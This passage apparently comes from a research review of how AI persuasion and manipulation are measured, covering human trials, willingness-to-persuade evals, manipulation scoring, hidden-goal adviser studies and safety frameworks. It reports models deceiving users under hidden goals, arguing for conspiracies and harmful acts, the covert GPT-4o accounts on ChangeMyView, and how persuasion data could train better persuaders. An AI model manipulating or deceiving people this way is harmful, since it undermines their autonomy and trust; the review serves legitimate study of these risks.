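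In the 2025 study, telling a model to invent information had not made it more persuasive. The two results may be compatible, because a persuader has plenty of true facts to use for or against a housing policy but far fewer to support the claim that the moon landing was faked. Even with conspiracies, models that made more false claims weren't reliably more persuasive. Fact-checking rated 88.6% of Gemini's claims for conspiracies as false and 40.7% of Claude's, yet Claude increased belief more than Gemini did.

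GPT-5.2 isn't in the table because it usually refused to argue for the theory or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. That result shows that the model has a low propensity to promote conspiracies, but not how persuasive it would be if it tried.

The conversations affected people's beliefs differently from their willingness to post. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues had participants write a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory cut the proportion of people willing to share a post supporting it by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments in favour raised it by at most 8.8 points, depending on the model, and none of the increases was statistically clear. A benchmark that recorded only private belief would not have captured these effects on posting.

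### Feeling persuaded

Some studies measure success by asking people how persuasive their partner was. *Should I go vegan* (Chockkalingam, Hossein Alavi et al., 2025) paired people facing an everyday dilemma, such as whether to become vegan, with a persuader that knew nothing about them at the start, either another person or GPT-4. People perceived GPT-4 as more persuasive and more empathetic, while the human persuaders were better at discovering new information about the people they were trying to persuade.

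This finding concerns impressions, and someone can admire an argument for veganism without changing what they eat. It also suggests that a persuader can seem understanding without having learned much about the other person, so a high empathy rating is poor evidence of theory of mind.

Ratings sometimes track changes in belief. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down, it became less persuasive and got lower ratings for argument strength. But in the first conspiracy experiment, participants rated the arguments for a theory higher than those against it (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5), although the two sides moved belief by similar amounts. Across all four experiments, counting only the conversations where the model argued its assigned side, the AI that argued against the theory got higher overall ratings.

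Being convinced may also raise persuadees' ratings. In the donation trial, they rated the AI above the canvassers on all 14 questions about its techniques. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this may partly reflect "a general sense of having been convinced". Persuadees also judged honesty poorly in the policy conversations, where their sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

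### How long the change lasts

Participants usually give the second rating seconds after the conversation ends. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month later and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), David Rand, a senior researcher on that study and on a related one about elections, said that about half of the effect remained in Britain and a third in the United States.

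Most of the effect disappears over a longer period. In September 2026, five to ten months after the expert study's conversations about policy, 2,782 of the 4,055 persuadees answered a follow-up. In the conversations covered by their answers, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still 1.5 points ahead. When the donation group received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much people gave.

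The AI's effect didn't fade faster than the human persuaders' effect, even though its long, instant messages gave people little time to think about the arguments, which might be expected to make them forget sooner. About 14% of the AI's original effect remained, compared with 5% for the human persuaders, though the human figure is very uncertain.

Ethical obligations make it hard to measure how long induced belief in conspiracy theories lasts. Because Costello and colleagues had deliberately misled participants, they corrected the false claims immediately after the second rating, and belief in the theories fell below its starting level. This is good evidence that an immediate correction works, but it doesn't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted without one. Someone who meant to deceive people would not correct them.

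### Pleasing the researcher and answering twice

After ten minutes with a partner who argues for one side, a participant can probably guess what the study is about, and she may move the slider to be helpful. Researchers call this a demand effect. Comparing her with a control group that talked about holidays can't remove the effect, because that conversation doesn't create the same expectation.

The available evidence suggests that the problem is usually small. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a 2019 test by Mummolo and Peterson with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the results. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) instead asked participants what they thought the study was for, and most didn't guess that it was about the model's influence on them. This finding doesn't carry over to an open debate,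 where the persuader's aim is obvious.

Costello and colleagues reply that a wish to please should have affected posts as much as beliefs, yet arguments for a conspiracy moved only beliefs. This is reasonable but not decisive, because saying you'd publicly share a conspiracy theory is more embarrassing than moving a slider to report believing it. Another reply, from the expert study, is that effects still present months later are hard to explain as politeness or carelessness. This is more convincing for the 1.9 points that lasted than for the 11 that didn't. The comparison between AI and human persuaders is more reliable, because persuadees didn't know which they had and would have had similar reasons to please both.

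When participants answer the same question before and after a persuasion attempt, their wish to look consistent may also hide some of the persuasion, as with Moore and colleagues' turn-by-turn ratings. A control group corrects for any change that repeating the question causes by itself, but not for how repetition affects people's responses to arguments. Researchers could test for this effect by skipping the first rating for a random half of participants and comparing the two halves' final answers.

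Participants can also become practised over repeated conversations, and persuadees in the three policy experiments had about four each. Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of earlier conversations and found that the AI's advantage was already present in people's first session.

### Who would have this conversation unpaid

Participants in the 2025 study could leave after two turns and keep their full fee, but they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. The researchers reasonably take this as a sign that people found the conversations engaging. It is weaker evidence that they would have started such a conversation on their own, because they had already signed up for a paid survey. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves call people's willingness to engage a critical bottleneck, since the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade people best may also be the hardest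 to get them to have.

Suppose one in 50 people invited to chat with a political AI accepts, and the AI moves those who accept by 12.9 points. The average change among everyone invited would be about 0.26 points. A leaflet that moves its readers by only one point would produce a larger average change, 0.5 points, if half the recipients read it.

Simon argues on similar grounds that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is useful for a campaign, but much smaller than the near-zero cost of generating the text might suggest.

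Linch thinks today's AI is somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion, giving more weight to its apparently modest influence in the world than to the trials. But its influence could be modest because few people listen to it, in which case we learn little about how persuasive it is to those who do.

Linch also describes an experiment on unpaid people. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on ChangeMyView, which changed people's minds more successfully than about 98% of the forum's users. The accounts lied about who they were, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. The posters hadn't agreed to take part, but they had come to the forum asking for arguments, so the result shows that a model can persuade unpaid people who already want a debate.

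To study everyone else with consent and without deception, researchers could recruit a panel for regular opinion surveys and offer a random half of its members an optional, unpaid conversation with an AI. They would then send the next survey to the whole panel, including those who ignored the offer.

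## Measuring manipulation and the potential for misuse

Suppose a promoter wants to use a language model to talk people into buying a worthless investment fund. A high persuasion score suggests that the model could help him, but he can't do much damage unless four things are true:

- The model will make the attempt when he asks.
- Its arguments change what real people believe or do.
- It uses manipulative means, or the people it persuades come to harm.
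- He can get enough people to talk to it.

A low figure for any one of these limits the damage. Suppose he messages a million people and 2% reply. The model complies in 60% of those conversations and persuades 5% of the people it tries to persuade. He then has 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 600 victims. Doubling the model's persuasiveness would double that number, and so would doubling the reply rate. These figures are invented, and none of the tests described here provides real figures for every step.

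The Attempt to Persuade Eval in *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measures only whether a model will try to persuade. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also examines whether the model's methods are manipulative. Akbulut and colleagues and Shen and colleagues measure how models with hidden goals affect real people, though with little at stake. The success rates in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) are easy to quote, but they show how often models swayed a simulated voter. They don't establish whether a model will try to persuade, whether its methods are manipulative, or how it affects real people. None of these tests measures whether an operator could reach people at scale.

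### Whether a model will try

Kowal and colleagues define a persuasion attempt as any content whose apparent goal is to shape someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it succeeds. They score attempts because an argument that fails with one listener may work on another, and someone sending millions of messages needs only a few successes. Scoring attempts also lets researchers check whether a model would argue for joining a terrorist group, when a trial that tried to persuade people to join would be unethical.

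The test has 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, weakening human control over AI, and acts that almost everyone considers seriously wrong, such as torture and human trafficking. The model being tested is instructed to persuade a user of the statement. GPT-4o plays the user, whose belief in the statement starts between 0 and 20 out of 100. After each message from the tested model, a second copy of GPT-4o judges whether the message was an attempt to persuade, and another model checks for refusals.

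Some replies are neither attempts nor refusals. Told to promote a crime against children, Qwen3-32b instead described how police use decoys to catch offenders.

Every model tried to persuade the user on all the harmless topics. On controversial issues and human control of AI, only Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini ever refused. The models differed much more on the 100 seriously harmful topics. GPT-4o tried to persuade the user in its first message on 59 of them, and Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on about 30 each. Several others, including o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet, refused nearly all of them.

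GPT-4o's refusals depended on how the user framed the request. It refused every time the user asked for direct help with the same 100 acts. Its safety training apparently covered helping with a crime but not recommending one.

Large differences between models are more reliable than the exact percentages, because the set-up could easily produce a gap of five points but not one between 60% and almost zero. In a later run with the same persuadee and evaluator, GPT-4o's rate on the harmful topics was 64%. With four other evaluators, the rate for the same conversations ranged from 56% to 65%. Replacing the persuadee with Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered GPT-4o's refusals from 28% to 19%, so even a measure of willingness depends somewhat on the persuadee.

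Three researchers also labelled a sample of messages, and the evaluator agreed with their majority label 84% of the time. Agreement was 77% on the harmful topics, where the label matters most. The sample left out refusals, which are easy to spot, and deliberately included rare cases, so agreement in ordinary use is probably higher.

The evaluator, GPT-4o, can't reliably tell how good an attempt at persuasion is. When Kowal and colleagues instructed models to persuade with a specified strength, GPT-4o identified the right level 86% of the time when there were two levels and about 2% of the time when there were a hundred. In one conversation, GPT-4o-mini argued that attacking strangers in the street could be a "wake-up call" for society. The evaluation counts this as an attempt, just as it would count a subtle appeal from a skilled recruiter.

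The category on human control tests only whether a model will argue for weakening its own safeguards when instructed to. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that they do not test whether a model would quietly pursue this aim on its own, which would be a different danger.

The models in this test date from 2024 and 2025. Costello and colleagues' conspiracy trial partly updates its findings. GPT-5.2 usually refused to argue for false theories, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 argued for them effectively. Someone promoting a false theory can choose which model to use, so GPT-5.2's refusals won't protect anyone if another capable model will argue for the theory.

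### Scoring manipulative techniques

A model that agrees to sell the fund might still describe it honestly. Yue and colleagues test which methods a model uses in 1,000 scenarios where a user asks for help with a purchase, a life decision, an emotional problem, a public controversy or an unclear rule. GPT-4o plays the user for four turns, then scores the model from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies, including fabrication, false urgency, flattery and emotional blackmail, for a maximum total of 150.

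Of the 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points, significantly above the other nine. These four also rank among the five most capable of the tested models on a public leaderboard, so manipulation may be linked to capability, although GPT-5.4 ranks second on the leaderboard and was not in the high-scoring group. Yue and colleagues reasonably suggest that training can make a model capable without making it manipulative.

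Each model's prompt calls it "a dialogue-guiding AI", gives it a hidden target and a description of the user's weaknesses, and forbids it to mention the target. This is a sensible test of misuse, because the promoter might write much the same prompt. The scores are much weaker evidence of what a model would do without such a prompt, and they don't show how often these models manipulate ordinary users.

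The prompt also produces some of the behaviour that the judge penalises. Two of the three most common strategies are "tactical deception" (appearing to share the user's goals while pursuing others) and "strategic sandbagging" (hiding an aim behind apparent neutrality). A model that follows the instruction to keep its target secret is likely to be penalised for both.

The judge, GPT-4o, has instructions that push scores up further: find as many strategies as possible, avoid giving zeros lightly, and treat even one extra sympathetic sentence as possible manipulation. A follow-up experiment suggests that these instructions cause errors. Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to put objectivity and the user's independence first. Its scores for emotional blackmail and for encouraging dependence fell, but its scores for tactical deception, sandbagging and vagueness rose. The researchers suggest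 that the model was only phrasing things more cautiously, in which case the total score counts caution as manipulation.

The judge's scores agreed only moderately with those of human annotators, who scored 1,680 of the conversations. After adjustment for how harshly each annotator marked, the correlation was 0.459, so the judge's scores account for about a fifth of the variation in the annotators' adjusted scores (0.459² ≈ 0.21). Yue and colleagues call this strong evidence of consistency, which seems too generous.

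They also report that users resisted less when models manipulated more, with a correlation of −0.89. But GPT-4o played the user and scored both the manipulation and the resistance. Its instructions for playing the user included a 30–60% chance of wavering whenever the model touched on a weak point. The correlation is also based on 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario, which hide most of the variation between conversations. It shows that the simulation is internally consistent, but a real person might have responded differently, for example by ending the conversation.

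### Ten thousand people and a hidden goal

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants formed a view on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. The funds and supplements were fictitious. Participants then either talked to the model for at least five turns or turned over information cards that favoured one side.

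Both versions of the model had a hidden goal. One was instructed to use manipulative techniques, and the other was instructed not to deceive the participant or invent information. The table, calculated from the study's results, shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side ended up on the promoted side.

| | Cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
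| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The largest concerns people who already favoured the promoted fund. When the model had instructions to manipulate, 316 of them moved much further towards it and 328 did not. With the cards, 99 did and 489 did not. The odds ratio is

(316 / 328) / (99 / 489) = 4.76

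The share of people who moved rose from 17% to 49%, so they were just under three times as likely to move, not almost five times.

The finance results suggest that the model could help someone promote an investment, but they don't show that it can cause financial harm. It promoted the safe fund to some participants and the risky one to others, and the main sum was imaginary. Participants also believed they could invest a small real bonus in the strategy they had chosen. About 60% chose to do so after talking to either version of the model, compared with 52% after reading the cards. Behaviour changed less on public policy. About 40% of people signed a petition after talking to the model, compared with 34% after reading the cards. The difference in donations, 15% with the model and 12% with the cards, may be due to chance.

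The choice of cards affects all these comparisons. In the health study, the cards were presented as reviews by people who had tried the supplements, and they were more persuasive than the cards in the other studies. Participants also found the model repetitive when it talked about health. A weak model and a strong set of cards could produce the same result, so the study can't show that people are harder to influence about their health than about their money.

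More manipulation did not reliably mean more influence. On public policy, the version instructed to manipulate used manipulative cues in more than three times as many replies as the version without those instructions, but changed hardly any more minds. It did better in three comparisons. In the health study, it won over more of the people who initially preferred the other supplement (55% against 41%) and strengthened more of the existing preferences for the promoted one (59% against 50%), although the cards strengthened about as many (58%). In the finance study, it moved more of those who already favoured the promoted fund (49% against 42%). However, Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, so they can't say whether the model used more cues or more effective ones in the domains where manipulation seemed to work.

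People were persuaded less in policy conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it attacked an outside group or cast doubt on sources such as the news. As with the guilt appeals in PersuasionForGood, the model may have used guilt because someone was already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues also tested many such associations without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some may be due to chance.

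The cue counts are approximate. The model judge labeled about 95% of clear examples correctly, but it matched human labels on only 57% of difficult ones. Experts didn't agree very much with either the judge or lay annotators, though they agreed slightly more with the judge.

When simulated participants replaced the real ones, manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of replies from the version instructed to manipulate and 22.3% of replies from the other, more than twice the rates with real people. Simulated users may therefore inflate measures of how often a model manipulates, as well as measures of how well manipulation works. This is another reason to be careful with the CogManip scores.

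A larger problem is that the study had no honest model for comparison. Both versions were designed to hide their goal, and the cards differed from them in format as well as content. Some people might have changed their minds after any good conversation about the policy. To measure what the manipulation added, researchers would need a third version that disclosed its goal and argued for the same side with sound evidence.

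The results also varied between countries. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, participants in India strengthened their existing beliefs less often but were more willing to sign up for something or give up money. A developer that tested a model only on British and American participants would have missed these differences.

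### Advisers with hidden incentives

The promoter might prefer to have his model pose as a neutral adviser. Shen and colleagues studied this with 1,035 people in the US and the UK, who each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or whether mental health apps work. GPT-4o then advised them for five to ten turns. In some conversations it had a hidden harmful aim, such as making the user depend on it or selling a product. In others its hidden aim was meant to benefit the user, and for a comparison group it had no hidden aim.

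Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. For example, people who asked about mental health apps rated the claim that paid tools generally work better than free practices.

Shen and colleagues used the conversations to check four published methods for detecting manipulation or judging the quality of persuasion. The methods produced nine scores, and eight had no clear relation to how far people's ratings moved. One of the eight came from MentalManip, the dataset of film dialogue. The ninth, an overall rating of persuasiveness, correlated only weakly with the change in ratings (0.137).

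The detectors can still be useful because they look for manipulative language, and an adviser that lies to someone wrongs her even if she doesn't believe the lie. The comparison also counted movement in either direction, so it didn't distinguish people who moved toward the adviser's position from those who moved away from it. But a developer's report that a detector found little manipulation doesn't show that the model has little influence.

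Language models did somewhat better when asked to predict each person's second rating from her first rating and the conversation. Predicted and actual changes had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, but the errors were still large. Predicting the average change for everyone would give a typical error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of the actual changes. By the same measure, GPT-4o's error was 20 points and Llama 3.1 70B's was 21.9. Adding the person's demographic details and personality scores made little consistent difference.

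Reading a transcript is therefore a poor substitute for asking the person, even when the reader knows what she thought beforehand. Shen and colleagues asked people immediately afterwards, so they do not know whether the changes lasted. They also deliberately avoided high-stakes questions.

### Success rates of 82–99%

Liu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory tested ten models on a task called attitude reversal. They reported "successful persuasion" rates of 82.2% to 98.8% in version 1.5 of their risk report, dated February 2026.

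This test used a simulated voter as the target of persuasion and counted any shift in the intended direction as a success. A voter who still opposed a proposal, but slightly less than before, would therefore count. The report also summarizes an experiment on people from version 1.0, but the new rates don't come from it.

In a second test, the models tried to influence how a simulated persuadee voted. The table shows five of the ten.

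| Model | Success, attitude test | Average shift, attitude test | Success, voting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.8% | 4.87 | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 5.21 | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 95.5% | 3.25 | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.6% | 2.69 | 65.3% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 82.2% | 3.64 | 94.4% |

Doubao-Seed-1.8 ranked last of the ten models in the attitude test and first in the voting test. It also moved the voter further on average than Qwen3-Max did, despite succeeding less often. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between the two success rates is only about 0.10. The tests don't measure a single ability that would let a regulator identify the most dangerous persuader among these models.

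Liu and colleagues conclude that language models have a "compliance-obedience bias", a tendency to give in to whoever is talking to them. This is a reason to doubt that the success rates reflect the persuaders' skill, because a high rate is weaker evidence of skill if the voter is unusually compliant. They nevertheless use the results as evidence of both the models' compliance and the persuaders' skill.

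Their attempt to fix the problem shows how much the persuadee matters. They trained two Qwen models to resist persuasion, using 9,566 records of human behaviour to which GPT-4o had added reasoning, and measured how far eight persuaders moved each model before and after training. The average shift for the larger model fell from 3.29 to 1.68. For the smaller one, the report gives a fall from 3.56 to 1.34, or 62%, but the eight results it lists average 3.33 before training, which makes the fall about 60%. The same persuader, Qwen-2.5-72B, moved the smaller model by 3.14 before training and 0.60 after.

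The success rates show that these models can usually move one particular simulated voter at least a little, which may be relevant where software agents negotiate or vote on people's behalf. A stronger claim would need a comparison with the naive persuader that Moore and colleagues used, to measure how far the voter would move without any reason to. Claims about elections would have to be tested on people.

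### What harmless scenarios leave out

DailyPersuasion and CToMPersu contain many harmless scenarios, such as one in which Mia wants her roommate to cook more. Scores on these scenarios don't measure a model's willingness to do harm, because every model that Kowal and colleagues tested would argue for harmless claims.

Harmless scenarios may also be a poor guide to whether harmful persuasion would work. Someone who gets bad advice about cooking loses very little, whereas someone deciding whether to put her savings into a fund has good reason to be suspicious. The person giving cooking advice also has true reasons to offer, but the fund's promoter doesn't, so his model has to invent some or leave out whatever would put buyers off. When Costello and colleagues told a model to be truthful, its arguments for conspiracy theories became much less persuasive. A harmless scenario seldom forces a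 model to choose between being truthful and being persuasive.

Harmless tests are more informative when the misuse looks just like legitimate persuasion. Suppose a fraudster sets up a fake children's charity and gives a model the same task as in Hackenburg and colleagues' donation trial. The model could use the same appeals, and they would probably work about as well. The model would have no obvious reason to refuse, and a detector would find only the language of an honest fundraiser, because the difference is in where the money goes. Here, the donation trial is better evidence of the danger than a test made up of shocking requests, and checking who is using the model would help more than training it to refuse.

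### What safety frameworks ask for

Developers and regulators disagree about whether a persuasion test should affect the release of a model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities the company tracks, included persuasion until a revision in April 2025 removed it. OpenAI said it would instead handle the risk through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures depend mostly on evidence of what users do. That evidence addresses the question of reach, which laboratory tests leave open, but it becomes available only after a model is released.

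Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework defines capability levels that call for extra precautions, and the new level covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm. DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro under this framework included results from the method that Akbulut and colleagues describe. Their comparison with information cards can show that a model influences people more than reading material does, but it can't by itself establish what odds ratio would make severe harm likely, because that also depends on who uses the model and how many people they reach.

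The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, developers who sign must assess four risks: harmful manipulation; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of control. They must evaluate the model and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The Code allows methods including benchmarks, simulations, adversarial testing and studies with people. A developer could submit success rates against a simulated voter or a trial with ten thousand participants, although the two support very different conclusions.

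As Akbulut and colleagues point out, both the AI Act and the Code define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Researchers can't ethically cause significant harm in order to measure it, so evidence gathered before a model's release will always be indirect. Akbulut and colleagues use small decisions about money as a stand-in for serious ones. They also count manipulative cues, partly because manipulation can wrong someone even when it fails, and partly because a developer can observe the cues before anyone outside a study has used the model.

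### Training persuaders on the same data

A dataset that records what a persuader said and how much the listener's beliefs changed can help researchers measure persuasion, but it can also help someone train a better persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), for example, trained a model on such conversations to predict changes in belief, then used it to pick the most persuasive replies. Shen and colleagues set models a similar prediction task so that developers can audit their products. The predictors they tested are weak, but a more accurate one could be used either to audit models or to make them more persuasive.

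A method for training a model to resist persuasion can just as easily be used to train one to persuade. Liu and colleagues rewarded the persuadee for keeping its position while a persuader argued with it. Rewarding the persuader for changing the persuadee's position would instead train persuasion, much as Cheng and You did with their environments built from human dialogue. A persuadee that resists more realistically would also give a persuader more useful practice.

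Datasets differ in how much they would help a manipulator. Training on DailyPersuasion mostly teaches a model to satisfy a listener that GPT-4 made up. The Attempt to Persuade Eval contains harmful statements, but its main results don't measure changes in human belief, so they offer little guidance on what works. Conversations with real people, paired with their ratings before and after, are the best evidence of influence, so they are also the most useful material for increasing it. Shen and colleagues have published their dataset, and Akbulut and colleagues say they aim to release theirs.

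Withholding everything would also be harmful, because outsiders could not check a developer's claims. For example, the percentages for Gemini 3 Pro in the table above come from counts that Akbulut and colleagues published alongside their odds ratios. Researchers could publish the instructions, scoring code and counts openly, and share the conversations linked to each person's change in belief only with people who explain how they plan to use them. Fewer people would then check the underlying data, but anyone could still rerun the test with new participants.
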